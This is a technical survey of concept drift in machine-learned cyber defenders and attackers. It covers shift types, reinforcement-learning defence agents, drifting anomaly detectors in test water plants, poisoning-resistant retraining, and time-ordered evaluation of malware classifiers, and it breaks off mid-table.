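# Concept drift in learned cyber attackers and defenders

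## What drift is, and who the learned attackers and defenders are

Machine learning assumes that the data a model meets in use will resemble its training data. When the surroundings change and the model stays the same, that assumption stops holding and the model's answers get worse. This is usually called concept drift. Computer security is a hard setting for trained models, partly because an opponent wants them to fail and partly because no two installations are quite alike. Two water plants seldom run the same pumps on the same schedule, and an office network keeps gaining and losing machines and changing addresses. The process configuration of a plant or network is its settings, equipment, timing, layout and normal workload. A model trained under one configuration can fail under another even if nobody has tampered with it.

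Governments already warn operators about drift. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) about using AI in the computer systems that control physical machinery. It lists "AI Model Drift" among the risks and attributes it to new data unlike the initial training data and to changes in the production process.

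### Detectors, response agents and attack agents

A learned defender is a security program whose choices come from training. Many learned defenders only score data. These detectors take in a sensor reading, a network connection or a file, compute how unusual or suspicious it is, and raise an alarm if the score passes a threshold. For example, according to CISA guidance, some modern programmable controllers, the small industrial computers that regulate a local process, run a lightweight model that looks for anomalies locally. Two figures describe how well a detector works. Recall is the share of real attacks it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of normal readings or events it flags. The CISA guidance treats alarm errors as a risk in their own right because they distract operators, cause needless downtime and can lead to further human mistakes.

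Other learned defenders act on the network. King, Bowman and Huang (2025), in *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describe agents that watch a network without human intervention and can change firewall rules or reset machines to stop an intruder from spreading. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) tests another agent on a cyber range, a practice network that runs real software. This range has 37 virtual machines, with simulated staff working on them. The agent learned its job in a simulator and can shut down or isolate hosts (the individual computers on the network). A mistaken action takes a working machine away from the person using it, whereas a detector's mistaken alarm takes up someone's attention.

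A learned attacker is an attack program whose choices come from training. Researchers build them to study how attacks unfold and to test networks with the owner's permission. *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (Ondřej, Shin and colleagues, 2026) uses NetSecGame, a free simulator of a company network, with a scenario of 11 hosts spread over four networks. The attacker sees only what it has discovered so far and can choose only actions that involve those things. The researchers estimate that the scenario has about 7.8 × 10^17 possible states, far too many for a table that lists the best move in each. Some of the attackers in the study learned inside the simulator, while others run on large language models that had already received general training elsewhere.

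The usual way to train an agent that acts is reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns by trial and error. At each step it receives an observation, picks an action and gets a numerical reward. The rule by which it picks its next action from what it observes is its policy, and training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward over time. Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, write that total as

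G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. In the network defence tasks that they describe, the observation might be one bit per host (compromise detected or not), the actions are things like scanning or restoring a host, and a designer might set the rewards at −2 when a host is compromised, −1 for restoring one and +0.1 for leaving things alone. The environment is everything other than the agent, which includes the ordinary users and the attacker. Because the agent learns from its mistakes, and a live network is a bad place to make them, training normally takes place in a simulator.

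Those sample rewards show why a policy can be right on one network and wrong on another. In a simplified case, an agent responds to an alert on a single host and looks only one step ahead, and restoring the host always prevents the harm. Restoring gives a reward of −1. Leaving the host alone earns 0.1 but loses 2 if the alert is genuine, so its expected reward is 0.1 − 2p, where p is the probability that the alert is genuine. Restoring is therefore better when p exceeds 0.55. If 70% of alerts on the training network are genuine, training will favour restoring. If the agent then moves to a network where busier users set off more harmless alerts, and only 30% are genuine, leaving the host alone has an expected reward of −0.5, compared with −1 for restoring. The unchanged policy would still restore the host, so the agent would keep resetting healthy machines.

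### Three kinds of shift

The standard definitions come from classification, the task of assigning each input to a class. Write x for the input, such as a sensor reading or the features of a file, and y for the right answer, such as "attack" or "normal". The joint distribution P(x, y) gives how often each combination of input and answer occurs. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, define dataset shift as any difference between this distribution in training and in use. Distribution shift is another name for the same thing. The joint distribution splits into factors in two ways,

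P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x) = P(x | y) P(y),

where P(y | x) is the probability of an answer given the input and P(x | y) the probability of an input given the answer. The types of shift differ in which factor moves.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the right answer for any given input, P(y | x), does not. For example, a company starts nightly backups, and its intrusion detector receives large transfers that were rare in training but are still harmless. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, note that researchers also call this virtual drift, because the correct boundary between the classes has not moved. That name can understate the problem, because a model has learned the boundary only where it had training data, and its output on unfamiliar inputs is more or less a guess. The inputs and the right answers can also change together,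 so *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) proposes the term "pure covariate drift" for cases where P(y | x) does not change.

Label shift, or prior probability shift, is a change in how common each answer is. P(y) changes while P(x | y) stays the same. *Active learning for data streams* (2023) gives the example of influenza, whose frequency depends heavily on the season and on outbreaks. In security, label shift occurs when attacks become more frequent but look the same as before. A detector's recall and false alarm rate then stay the same, but the share of its alarms that are genuine rises. For a detector with a recall of 84% and a false alarm rate of 0.27%, about 24% of alarms are genuine if one reading in a thousand belongs to an attack, and about 76% if one in a hundred does. So P(y | x) can change under label shift too, as *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world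 Data* (2020) notes in general terms.

Concept drift in the strict sense is a change in how inputs (x) relate to the right answer (y). Moreno-Torres and colleagues, who prefer the name concept shift, distinguish two forms by the direction of causation. When the input determines the answer, P(y | x) changes while P(x) stays the same. When the answer produces the input, as a disease produces symptoms, P(x | y) changes while P(y) stays the same. Attack detection mostly fits the second case, because the attack produces the odd traffic or reading.

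Strict concept drift can also be hard to notice. Michel, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* that the overall distribution of the data can look the same while the decision boundary has become wrong. Anyone can track the inputs as they arrive, but somebody has to supply correct answers to reveal that the same input now calls for a different answer. In security, correct answers tend to be slow and expensive to get.

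Security researchers use the term "concept drift" loosely. In *ADAPT*, a paper on malware detection, Alam, Piplai and Rastogi (2025) set out the three shifts and then call all of them "concept drift". They describe this as common practice in machine learning for security and fairly point out that the individual effects are hard to tell apart with a finite set of samples. Lu and colleagues also count any change in the joint distribution over time as concept drift, whereas Michel and colleagues keep the term for changes in the behaviours themselves and use "data drift" where only their frequency changes. Such confusion dates back to at least 2012, when Moreno-Torres and colleagues found published definitions of covariate shift that contradicted each other on whether P(y | x) changes. Readers who see "concept drift" in a security paper can therefore assume only that the data after training differed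 in some way from the data before.

### How drift arrives, and from where

Drift also varies in how it unfolds. It is sudden when the new distribution replaces the old one in a single step, as when an operator changes a setting or an administrator renumbers a network. In gradual drift, the two coexist for a while. A company that replaces its laptops over six months will produce both old and new traffic patterns until the last old machine is gone. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) distinguishes gradual drift from incremental drift, where a single system changes in small steps. A pump slowly wearing out would be an example of incremental drift.

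Recurring drift is the return of an earlier state, and the seasons are the standard example. Lu and colleagues explain that research on the other types of drift aims for a small loss of accuracy and a fast recovery, but recurring drift requires finding the best match among the states already seen. A model that has overwritten its old knowledge cannot do that. Zha, Kang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Navigating the Latent Manifold*, a paper on network intrusion detection, that old traffic patterns often come back and that a model that has forgotten them may then raise more false alarms.

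Much drift comes from ordinary changes in the system, made without bad intent. Users take up new services, engineers adjust a process, and software gets updated. Zha and colleagues observe that even subtle shifts in harmless traffic can cause a sharp rise in false alarms. The same thing happens on the attackers' side. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (Kalný, Jureček and Stamp, 2026) cites an older classification of how malware evolves. It includes a purely environmental category, in which a new compiler version or library update alters the program even if its author intended no change in behaviour.

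Moving a model to another site has the same effect, even if no time passes. Moreno-Torres and colleagues mention a model trained on one continent and used on another. "Drift" is an odd word for this, but the mathematics is identical, because the new data come from a different P(x, y) than the training data. Zha and colleagues note that sites often cannot share their past traffic because it may contain sensitive information about users and the organisation. The team at the new site may then have the model but none of its training data.

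The remaining source of drift is an opponent who changes behaviour. Attackers adopt new tools as they appear, and according to Michel and colleagues they also change their tactics because security teams are tracking them. Unlike a software update or a change of site, an opponent may look for the model's weak points. Moreno-Torres and colleagues say that an adversary can introduce any type of dataset shift. A detector that has kept working through years of ordinary change may therefore still fail against an opponent. For a learned attacker, a defender who reconfigures the network causes the drift.

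In a live system these sources overlap, and a fall in accuracy does not show which of them caused it. When attackers and defenders both keep changing, the outcome also depends on how fast they adapt. One can model this speed with an adaptation rate, the chance per unit of time that a model that has not yet adapted to a new configuration does so.

### What a new configuration changes for an agent

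An agent's actions affect what it sees next, so pairs of inputs and right answers are not quite enough to describe drift for an agent. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, handle this by adding a context to the usual description of a reinforcement learning problem. The context is a set of parameters that stays fixed during a run but can differ between runs. It determines the starting situation, what the agent observes, how the environment responds and what earns a reward. For a cyber agent, the process configuration is a large part of the context.

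Sometimes a new configuration changes only what an agent observes. In an experiment by Ondřej and colleagues, only the network addresses differ between training and test. The same plan of attack would still work, but attackers whose policies depend on particular addresses fail. Many defenders have a similar weakness because they receive the state of the network as a fixed list of hosts. King and colleagues report that reordering the list can make such an agent perform no better than random choice.

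The environment's response to an action can also change. If a new firewall separates two parts of the network, a step that used to work fails. A defence agent's environment includes the attacker, so an attacker with a different strategy also changes how the environment responds, even if the network itself is the same.

The set of actions can also change. When a network gains a host, a defence agent that can restore or isolate each host has more possible actions, and a policy built around a fixed list does not include them. King and colleagues say that such an agent would need full retraining, and they avoid this by defining actions as operations that apply to any host. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025) likewise reports that many existing agents would need retraining for a network of a different layout or size. The scheme of Kirk and colleagues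 does not cover this case, because it lets nearly everything vary with the context but assumes a fixed set of actions, which company networks often do not have.

The common measure of the damage is the generalisation gap. For a policy π, Kirk and colleagues define it as

GenGap(π) = R(π, training) − R(π, test),

where R is the expected total reward, averaged over the training environments in the first term and over the test environments in the second. If the agent gets no further training in the new environments, its use there is zero-shot transfer. An out-of-context test is a test in a process configuration that differs from the one used in training, and it is the kind of test that can expose a gap of this sort.

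The gap between training and test scores is easy to misread. Suppose agent A averages 90 points on its training networks and 70 on unseen ones, while agent B averages 68 and 65. The gap is 20 for A and 3 for B, although A does better on the unseen networks. Kirk and colleagues still see a case for choosing B, because its results in a new setting are less likely to differ from its training results. But an agent that acts at random has a gap of about zero, because it is equally bad everywhere. The gap also means little if the rewards are not comparable, as when an agent can lose twice as much on a network with twice as many hosts. Kirk and colleagues recommend reporting the gap alongside the test score, never instead of it. One method for narrowing the gap is domain randomisation, which means training an agent on many randomly varied versions of a simulator so that the real system resembles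 one of them.

### A worked example: one new set point

A single harmless change can damage a detector in two ways, as this example shows. Suppose a model predicts the water level in a tank every minute. The detector subtracts the prediction from the measured level and divides the difference by its typical size in normal operation. The result, called a standardised residual, normally follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The detector raises an alarm whenever the residual is above 3 or below −3. About 0.27% of normal readings fall outside those limits by chance. At one reading a minute, or 1,440 a day, that makes about 4 false alarms a day.

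An attack that shifts every reading by −4 centres the residuals on −4, one standard deviation beyond the lower limit, so the detector flags 84% of them.

Then the plant's engineers choose a new set point, the level the control system tries to hold, and nobody updates the model. Normal residuals now centre on +2. The upper limit is only one standard deviation away, so 15.9% of normal readings cross it, or about 228 a day. The same attack moves the average residual from +2 to −2, which is inside the limits, so the detector flags only 16% of the readings taken during the attack.

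| Situation | Normal readings flagged | False alarms a day | Attack readings flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change, limits at ±3 | 0.27% | about 4 | 84% |
| After the change, limits at ±3 | 15.9% | about 228 | 16% |
| After the change, limits widened to ±5 | 0.13% | about 2 | 0.13% |
| After the change, residual re-centred, limits at ±3 | 0.27% | about 4 | 84% |

The detector now flags normal readings and attack readings at the same rate, so an alarm carries no information about this attack. Waiting for several readings does not help. If the readings are independent, ten minutes of attack will set off at least one alarm with a probability of about 82%, but so will any ten ordinary minutes. Widening the limits until the alarms stop makes things worse, because at ±5 the detector raises almost no false alarms but also misses almost every attack reading. An attack that pushed readings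 up by 4 instead would be easier to catch than before, with 99.9% of its readings flagged.

This is a sudden drift caused by an ordinary change, and it is concept drift in the strict sense. Attacks are as frequent as before, so P(y) has not changed, but readings from both normal operation and attacks have shifted upwards, so P(x | y) has. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* notes that moving all the data in one direction can be enough to cause concept drift in this sense. The shift changes the right answer for a residual of −2. Before the change, normal operation and the attack were equally likely to produce it, whereas afterwards the attack is about 3,000 times likelier to do so. If one reading in a thousand belongs to an attack, the probability that a residual of −2 signals one has risen from 0.1% to about 75%, but the detector stays silent in both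 cases.

Subtracting 2 from every residual restores the original figures, but somebody has to know that the set point changed. A detector that re-centred itself whenever its readings moved would eliminate these false alarms, but it would also come to treat a lasting manipulation of the sensor as normal.

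## Attack detectors in water plants whose normal operation changes

Much of the research on drift in industrial detectors uses recordings from two small test plants. Secure Water Treatment (SWaT) purifies water in six stages and produces five gallons a minute (Nijsse, Su and colleagues, 2026, *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*). Water Distribution (WADI) is a scaled-down supply network with six consumer tanks. At each plant, researchers recorded normal operation and then staged attacks, for example by falsifying sensor readings or switching pumps. *DAICS* (Abdelaty, Doriguzzi-Corin and Siracusa, 2020) describes both recordings. SWaT has 25 sensors and 26 actuators (pumps and valves). Its recording covers 11 days at one reading a second, and all 36 attacks fall in the last four days. WADI has 69 sensors and 54 actuators, and its 15 attacks fall in the last two of 16 days.

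Real attacks on plants are too rare to learn from, so most detectors learn only what normal operation looks like. Some predict the coming readings from earlier ones. Others are autoencoders, neural networks that compress the current readings into a shorter list of numbers and then try to reconstruct the originals. In both cases, training makes the error small on attack-free data. If x₁ … x_d are the d readings at one moment and x̂₁ … x̂_d are the model's values for them, the error is typically

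e = [(x₁ − x̂₁)² + … + (x_d − x̂_d)²] / d,

and the detector raises an alarm when e exceeds a threshold. Researchers usually set the threshold at a high percentile of the errors on normal data. At the 99th percentile, 1% of normal readings should exceed it, provided that normal operation stays as it was.

### Normal readings that training never covered

Normal operation changed even within these recordings. Abdelaty and colleagues report that a SWaT water analyser reads between 251 and 272 microsiemens per centimetre in the training data but between 168 and 267 in the test data. A standby pump stays in one state throughout the training data and enters a second, equally normal state in the test data. Such a pump starts only when the main pump fails, so a week of trouble-free operation contains no example of it running. In WADI, one flow meter's range widens from 0–2.3 to 0–3.3 cubic metres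 an hour.

In *Where Does Detection Fail?*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this drift affects five published detectors. They calculated how far each detector's errors lay from their training average, allowing for the errors' usual spread and the correlations between them. This is the many-sensor counterpart of the standardised residual in the tank example. With the threshold at the 99th percentile of the training data, four of the detectors flagged between 78% and 80% of the normal SWaT readings instead of 1%. The fifth, GeCo, flagged 1.3%. GeCo derives explicit models of the process from normal data, whereas the other four rely on neural networks.

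One way to prevent false alarms from drifting sensors is to leave those sensors out. Nijsse and colleagues excluded SWaT's chemical analysers from their detector because the analysers' baselines had moved by as much as 18 standard deviations between recordings. But a detector built this way will miss any attack that shows up only in the excluded sensors.

### How DAICS updates its model

DAICS, the detector that Abdelaty and colleagues built for this problem, handles actuators and sensors separately. For the actuators, it stores every combination of states that occurs in the training data (146 in SWaT and 2,001 in WADI) and raises an alarm at any other combination. For the sensors, a neural network predicts readings from about a minute of earlier data. Its last layers split into sections, one for each group of sensors, each with its own alarm threshold. A second, smaller network adjusts these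 thresholds based on recent prediction errors.

The update begins when a technician marks an alarm as false. If the alarm came from the actuators, DAICS adds the new combination to its list. If it came from a group of sensors, DAICS trains only that group's section of the network, for 100 rounds on a batch of 32 samples that includes the false alarm. Training only one section makes the update fast. It took 0.4 seconds on SWaT and 0.8 seconds on WADI. Abdelaty and colleagues call the method few-time-steps learning.

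They ran the detector with and without this update and compared the F1 scores. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged readings that really belong to an attack:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Test plant | Update | F1 | False alarms in the test recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | off | 77.7% | 1,251 |
| SWaT | on | 88.9% | 645 |
| WADI | off | 56.2% | 684 |
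| WADI | on | 80.4% | 226 |

With the update on, recall was 86% on SWaT and 72% on WADI, and DAICS detected 33 of the 36 SWaT attacks and 14 of the 15 on WADI. The update clearly helps but leaves a heavy workload. On SWaT, it required 6.6 interventions an hour, or about 158 a day, in a plant far smaller than a city's waterworks. Adding a waiting period before each report reduced this to about one an hour but made DAICS miss five more attacks. The method also relies on the technician's judgement, because an attack marked as a false alarm would become part of the model of normal operation. Abdelaty and colleagues chose the detector's settings to maximise F1 on these same two datasets, so results at a new plant may well be worse.

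Abdelaty and colleagues also added random noise to the sensor readings in the test data, and DAICS missed more attacks as the noise grew. An older neural detector with a fixed threshold still caught nearly every SWaT attack, but only because it flagged most of the recording as attacks. Its precision was about 31%, and they judge its output would be unusable in a real plant.

### Plants with several normal modes

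Many plants move back and forth between familiar states, some of which are rare. In *Modeling Normal Is All You Need*, Apartsin and Aperstein (2026) grouped the normal data from SWaT, WADI and a third test plant, HAI, which combines a boiler, a steam turbine and water treatment, into clusters of similar states. By a standard statistical criterion, the best number of clusters was 25 for SWaT, 22 for WADI and 24 for HAI. The plants spend most of their time in a few of these states, and a single autoencoder tends to raise false alarms in the rare ones. Their proposed detector therefore compares each reading with the nearest cluster, even if the plant is rarely in that state.

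The Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers have used for three decades, has explicit operating modes that determine the proportions of its two liquid products, G and H. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection through Mass Repulsing Optimal Transport* (2025) covers six modes and notes that a detector trained in one is not guaranteed to work in another. In *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), Islam and Carden compared a single autoencoder trained on three modes together with separate autoencoders for each mode. They set every threshold at the 95th percentile of errors on normal data, which implies a false alarm rate of about 5%, or 24 a day at one reading every three minutes.

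On 28 types of equipment and process fault, the separate models did somewhat better than the shared model, though neither approach was strong. The separate models' average F1 was 53%, against 46% for the shared model, and their AUC was 0.72, against 0.68. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty or attacked reading scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

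The difference was much larger when the plant changed modes but the detector was not given the new mode. The separate models flagged every such change, while in the worst case the shared model flagged only two of nine. Islam and Carden see this as a weakness of the shared model, because a model that has learned all the modes cannot detect when the plant is in the wrong one. That matters if an intruder switched the mode. But if the switch was on the production schedule and nobody updated the detector, the separate models' alarms are all false. The separate models therefore need a trustworthy label for the current mode. Islam and Carden suggest that a future system could infer the mode from the sensor data, but this might bring back the same problem, because after an unauthorised switch the system could select the model for the new mode.

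Ordinary equipment faults cause similar confusion. Wicks's 2023 thesis, *Coevolving Cybersecurity Adversaries for Industrial Control Systems in Failure-Prone Environments*, compared detectors on data from small power grids with varying levels of electrical faults and overload, and found that such stress can make anomaly detectors perform worse. Repairs and breakdowns are routine in industry, so training data without them represent normal operation poorly.

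Good results on a simulator may also be weak evidence of how a detector will perform in a real plant. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) tested 11 detectors on the simulated Tennessee Eastman process and on a real test facility that circulates liquid sodium. Each detector was trained on normal data from the process where it would be used, and the disturbances had the same design in both. The comparison fixed the false alarm rate at 0.1%, which is about three false alarms a day for a detector that makes one decision every 30 seconds.

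At this rate, the best neural detector flagged all of the readings affected by a slow sensor drift in the simulator, but only 10% of such readings in the real facility. No neural detector flagged more than 12% of the affected readings for any disturbance there. The older statistical methods did much better. The best of them reached full recall on six of the seven shared disturbances in the simulator and on five in the real facility, although recall on one disturbance fell from 100% to 6%. The two processes differ in many ways, so the experiment cannot show that simulation caused the gap. The real facility was also in a steady state for nearly the whole recording, and detection could be even harder in a plant that often changes modes.

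### Retuning the threshold or refitting the reference

The simplest remedy is to leave the model alone and move the threshold. Shi and colleagues tried this on SWaT by setting the threshold at the 99th percentile of the preceding 12 hours, with a delay of one hour. They also tried a light form of retraining that leaves the neural network unchanged but recalculates the average and spread of the network's errors every hour from the same kind of window, and also retunes the threshold. It pauses when alarms become unusually frequent, to keep attacks out of the calculation. The table gives recall first and the false alarm rate second.

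| Detector | Original threshold | Retuned threshold | Refitted reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDN | 93.3% / 79.6% | 16.4% / 10.4% | 35.1% / 1.3% |
| FuSAGNet | 94.6% / 79.2% | 19.5% / 2.0% | 71.2% / 1.4% |
| TranAD | 93.4% / 78.3% | 1.0% / 2.2% | 7.1% / 2.1% |
| NSIBF | 94.1% / 80.3% | 71.1% / 3.3% | 40.2% / 4.7% |
| GeCo | 68.8% / 1.3% | 16.2% / 0.7% | 5.2% / 1.2% |

A new threshold was enough to make NSIBF usable, but FuSAGNet needed the refitted reference. Neither remedy worked for TranAD, which ranked attack readings below normal ones more often than not. A new threshold doesn't change the ranking, so it can't help when the ranking is wrong. Even the better results leave operators a lot of work, since NSIBF's 3.3% false alarm rate would mean about 95 false alarms a day at one decision every 30 seconds.

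GeCo had handled the drift well without an update, but both remedies removed most of its recall. The SWaT recording contains one very long attack, and a method that looks back over 12 hours gradually comes to treat that attack as normal operation. The pause prevented this for FuSAGNet but not for GeCo or TranAD.

Shi and colleagues propose a check for whether a detector needs an update, which requires no attack labels. It takes the median error in each hour, then the median of those hourly values, and recommends trying an update if the result is more than ten times the level expected from training. Across the five detectors on SWaT, WADI and HAI, the average AUC was 0.751 with no updates, 0.759 when every detector was updated and 0.809 when only the recommended ones were. On WADI, three detectors gained between 0.20 and 0.34. However, the check used each complete recording, so operators could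 not have used it during the recording. In a trial on short batches from a distillation plant, only 5 of the 17 recommended updates improved detection.

Operators often know about a change before any statistic shows it. *Real-time and adaptive anomaly detection algorithm for cyclostationary models* (2026) recommends using records of process changes to schedule retraining. After a change, the detector should stop making decisions, retrain on data from the new normal state and then resume. This avoids many false alarms, but it leaves the plant without that detector in the meantime, and somebody must confirm that the new state is normal.

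*TARD* (2025) builds similar knowledge into the model by separating control variables, which operators or the control system set, from sensor measurements. It treats a shift in the control variables, such as a new set point, as a new operating condition that the detector should adapt to, not necessarily as a fault or anomaly. This assumption fails if an intruder has changed the settings, so the plant still needs a separate check on who changed them.

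### Rules that hold in every mode

Some relations between sensors do not depend on the operating mode. Water that enters a tank must either stay there or leave. For a tank with cross-section A, the level change ΔL over a short time Δt follows from the inflow and outflow:

ΔL = (inflow − outflow) × Δt / A.

If A is 2 square metres and inflow exceeds outflow by 2 cubic metres an hour, the level should rise by about 1.4 millimetres in five seconds. A new set point changes the pump's running times but not this relation, which is an example of what engineers call a physical invariant. Another is that a running pump should produce roughly its usual flow and a stopped pump should produce none.

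Nijsse and colleagues extracted invariants automatically from attack-free data. For each tank, their program looks for a linear formula that predicts the level change from the flow meter readings. For each pump or valve, it looks for a stable flow for each state. To allow for noise, it sets each rule's tolerance at 1.5 times the 99.9th percentile of the rule's error in normal operation. It ignores pump and valve rules while the equipment is switching, because the flow takes a moment to settle.

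Five such rules covered 12 of 35 attack periods in SWaT, and 0.21% of normal readings broke at least one rule. Nine rules covered 20 attacks and raised this false alarm rate to 0.36%. Both rates are low, but an attack counted as covered if more than 1% of its readings broke a rule, which is a weaker standard than recall. Nijsse and colleagues added the extra rules after seeing that the smaller set had missed a long attack, so the higher coverage partly reflects hindsight.

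Invariants need meters in the right places. WADI does not measure what its consumers draw off, so the program found no reliable tank balance there, and the seven rules it did find covered only 3 of 14 attacks. In HAI it found just three weak balances and no pump or valve rules, which made the method useless there. Rules extracted from data also hold across modes only as long as the equipment stays the same. If engineers replaced the tank in the example with one of twice the cross-section, the level would rise half as fast and the old formula would be wrong.

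The low false alarm rates also come from the attack-free recording, which predates the shift that disrupted the neural detectors. GeCo's process models are perhaps the closest to such rules among the five detectors, so its results give some indirect evidence of how the rules would perform after the shift. Its false alarm rate was 1.3% in the later SWaT data, which suggests that relations between sensors can hold even when the sensors' ranges change. On WADI, though, its AUC was only 0.675.

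### Keeping a false normal out of the model

If a detector learns from recent data, an attacker can manipulate those data so that it treats abnormal operation as normal. Defences try to control which data the model learns from, or to limit the damage if bad data get in.

A robust drift detector examines new data before the model learns from them. In *Learn to Adapt*, Kuppa and Le-Khac (2022) designed one for settings where an attacker may be causing the drift. Their method trains a network to place similar samples close together and dissimilar ones far apart. It then compares each new sample with both individual known samples and the overall shape of each known class, because a sample may resemble one known example and still fit poorly with the group. The system sets aside samples that do not fit and creates a new class only when it has enough of them. Kuppa and Le-Khac report high accuracy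 and resistance to manipulated drift. Their motivating example is an industrial plant, but they tested the method on network traffic and web data, so its performance on plant sensors remains unknown.

Physical invariants can also filter training data. Nijsse and colleagues applied theirs to federated learning, in which several plants train a shared detector by exchanging model updates instead of raw data. Their filter excludes a plant's contribution if more than 1% of the readings in its training batch break a rule. It rejected none of 25 honest batches. In an experiment on SWaT data, three of ten participants supplied bad data, and the shared detector's recall on the targeted attacks fell by 11.7 percentage points. The filter removed 82% of that loss, even though the attackers knew the rules. But the ten simulated participants all used portions of one plant's record. Plants with different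 equipment would need different rules, and an attack that breaks no rule would still get through.

As another safeguard, the operator can keep data from a verified period of normal operation out of routine retraining and use them to check each new version of the model. One method that Nijsse and colleagues tested compares every participant's update with an update computed from reference data of this kind. Recall fell by 1.4 to 2.0 points with this method, compared with 6.0 to 8.6 points with plain averaging of the updates.

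The choice of model also matters, because bad data can enter the training set by accident, for instance when someone mislabels an attack period as normal. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, added attack readings to the normal training data of 11 detectors on SWaT and set the thresholds on separate, clean data. The detector with the best F1 after clean training, a neural network that reconstructs sequences of readings, fell from 88% to 44% when the added readings amounted to 1% of the training data. Principal component analysis, a simpler method that summarises the readings in a few linear combinations, started at 81% and never lost more than 4.5 points, even at 10%. But after clean training it missed 31% of attack readings, compared with 20% for the neural network. Random noise in the training data had little effect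 on any of the detectors at the level tested. For most detectors, Ozbek and colleagues mixed readings from the whole recording before dividing them into training and test sets. This largely removes the drift between training and test data, so a method that resists bad training data in this experiment may still fail when the plant changes.

Reference data held in reserve also go out of date. If they were recorded before a set point changed, legitimate new data would look suspicious by comparison. Staff therefore have to replace them after each confirmed change with data from a period they have checked without relying on the detector.

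## Malware classifiers that lose accuracy over the years

Malware collections provide the clearest record of drift over time. They cover years, whereas the plant recordings cover days or weeks. Most samples are also dated, so researchers can train a classifier on programs from one year and test it on programs from each later year.

The dates of malware samples are only approximate. Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) note in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* that a sample's creation date is generally unknown, so researchers use modification or collection dates instead. Kalný and colleagues discarded about 10% of their Windows samples because the date in the file did not fit the date of its first submission to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs.

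Unlike the plant detectors, malware classifiers learn from labelled examples of both malware and harmless software. Most use static features, which can be read from a file without running it, such as the permissions an app requests or the system functions it calls.

### How earlier tests inflated accuracy

By 2018, published Android malware classifiers had reached F1 scores of up to 0.99. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, tested two of them, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware. They first used the usual method, cross-validation, which shuffles the data and tests on each tenth in turn after training on the rest. DREBIN scored 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.83. When they trained the classifiers on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from 2015 and 2016, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32.

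Cross-validation mixes the years, so a classifier trains on apps newer than some of those it is tested on. This matters because malware comes in families of closely related programs. After shuffling, the training data probably include at least one member of every family. In real use, however, new families keep appearing after training ends.

Unrealistic proportions of malware caused a separate error. Malware makes up an estimated 6% to 19% of Android apps, but MaMaDroid's best published score came from data that were 86% malware. Pendlebury and colleagues kept the data in the correct time order and trained both classifiers on 90% malware. DREBIN scored 0.94 when the test data were also 90% malware but 0.45 when they were 10% malware. MaMaDroid scored 0.96 and 0.30. The high scores mean little, because a program that flagged every app would score 0.95 on a test with 90% malware.

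Pendlebury and colleagues propose three rules for a fair test of a malware classifier. All training samples must be older than all test samples, the test data must contain a realistic share of malware, and the malware and harmless apps must come from the same period. If the periods differ, the classifier may learn to tell old apps from new ones, for instance by system functions that did not exist earlier.

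### The area under time

A test in time order produces a series of scores. To summarise it, Pendlebury and colleagues introduced the area under time (AUT). If f₁ … f_N are the scores in N successive test periods, then

AUT = [(f₁ + f₂)/2 + (f₂ + f₃)/2 + … + (f_{N−1} + f_N)/2] / (N − 1).

Each term is the average of two neighbouring scores, and a classifier with perfect scores throughout has an AUT of 1. The table applies the formula to invented F1 scores for two classifiers over five quarters.

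| Classifier | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | AUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

For A, the averages of neighbouring scores are 0.85, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.35, which add up to 2.40, and dividing by 4 gives an AUT of 0.60. B has the higher AUT over all five quarters, but A has the higher AUT over the first three, 0.78 to 0.68, so the better choice depends on how long the classifier must run without retraining. In a real case reported by Pendlebury and colleagues, a deep-learning classifier had an AUT of 0.64 over 24 months and DREBIN had 0.58, but DREBIN did better in the first few months.

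The measure does not show how the scores declined over time. A's scores in reverse order would also give 0.60, so the full series is worth reporting too.

### Twelve years of Android apps

Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, assembled just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, leaving out 2015 for lack of data. They trained four common types of model on apps from 2013 and 2014, holding back the last month of each year to test them with little drift. The four included LightGBM and XGBoost, which combine many decision trees, and a support vector machine, which draws a single linear boundary between the classes.

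| Model | F1, held-back months of 2013–14 | F1, 2016–17 | F1, 2018–25 | Malware missed, 2018–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 97.5% | 59.5% | 47.2% | 64.1% |
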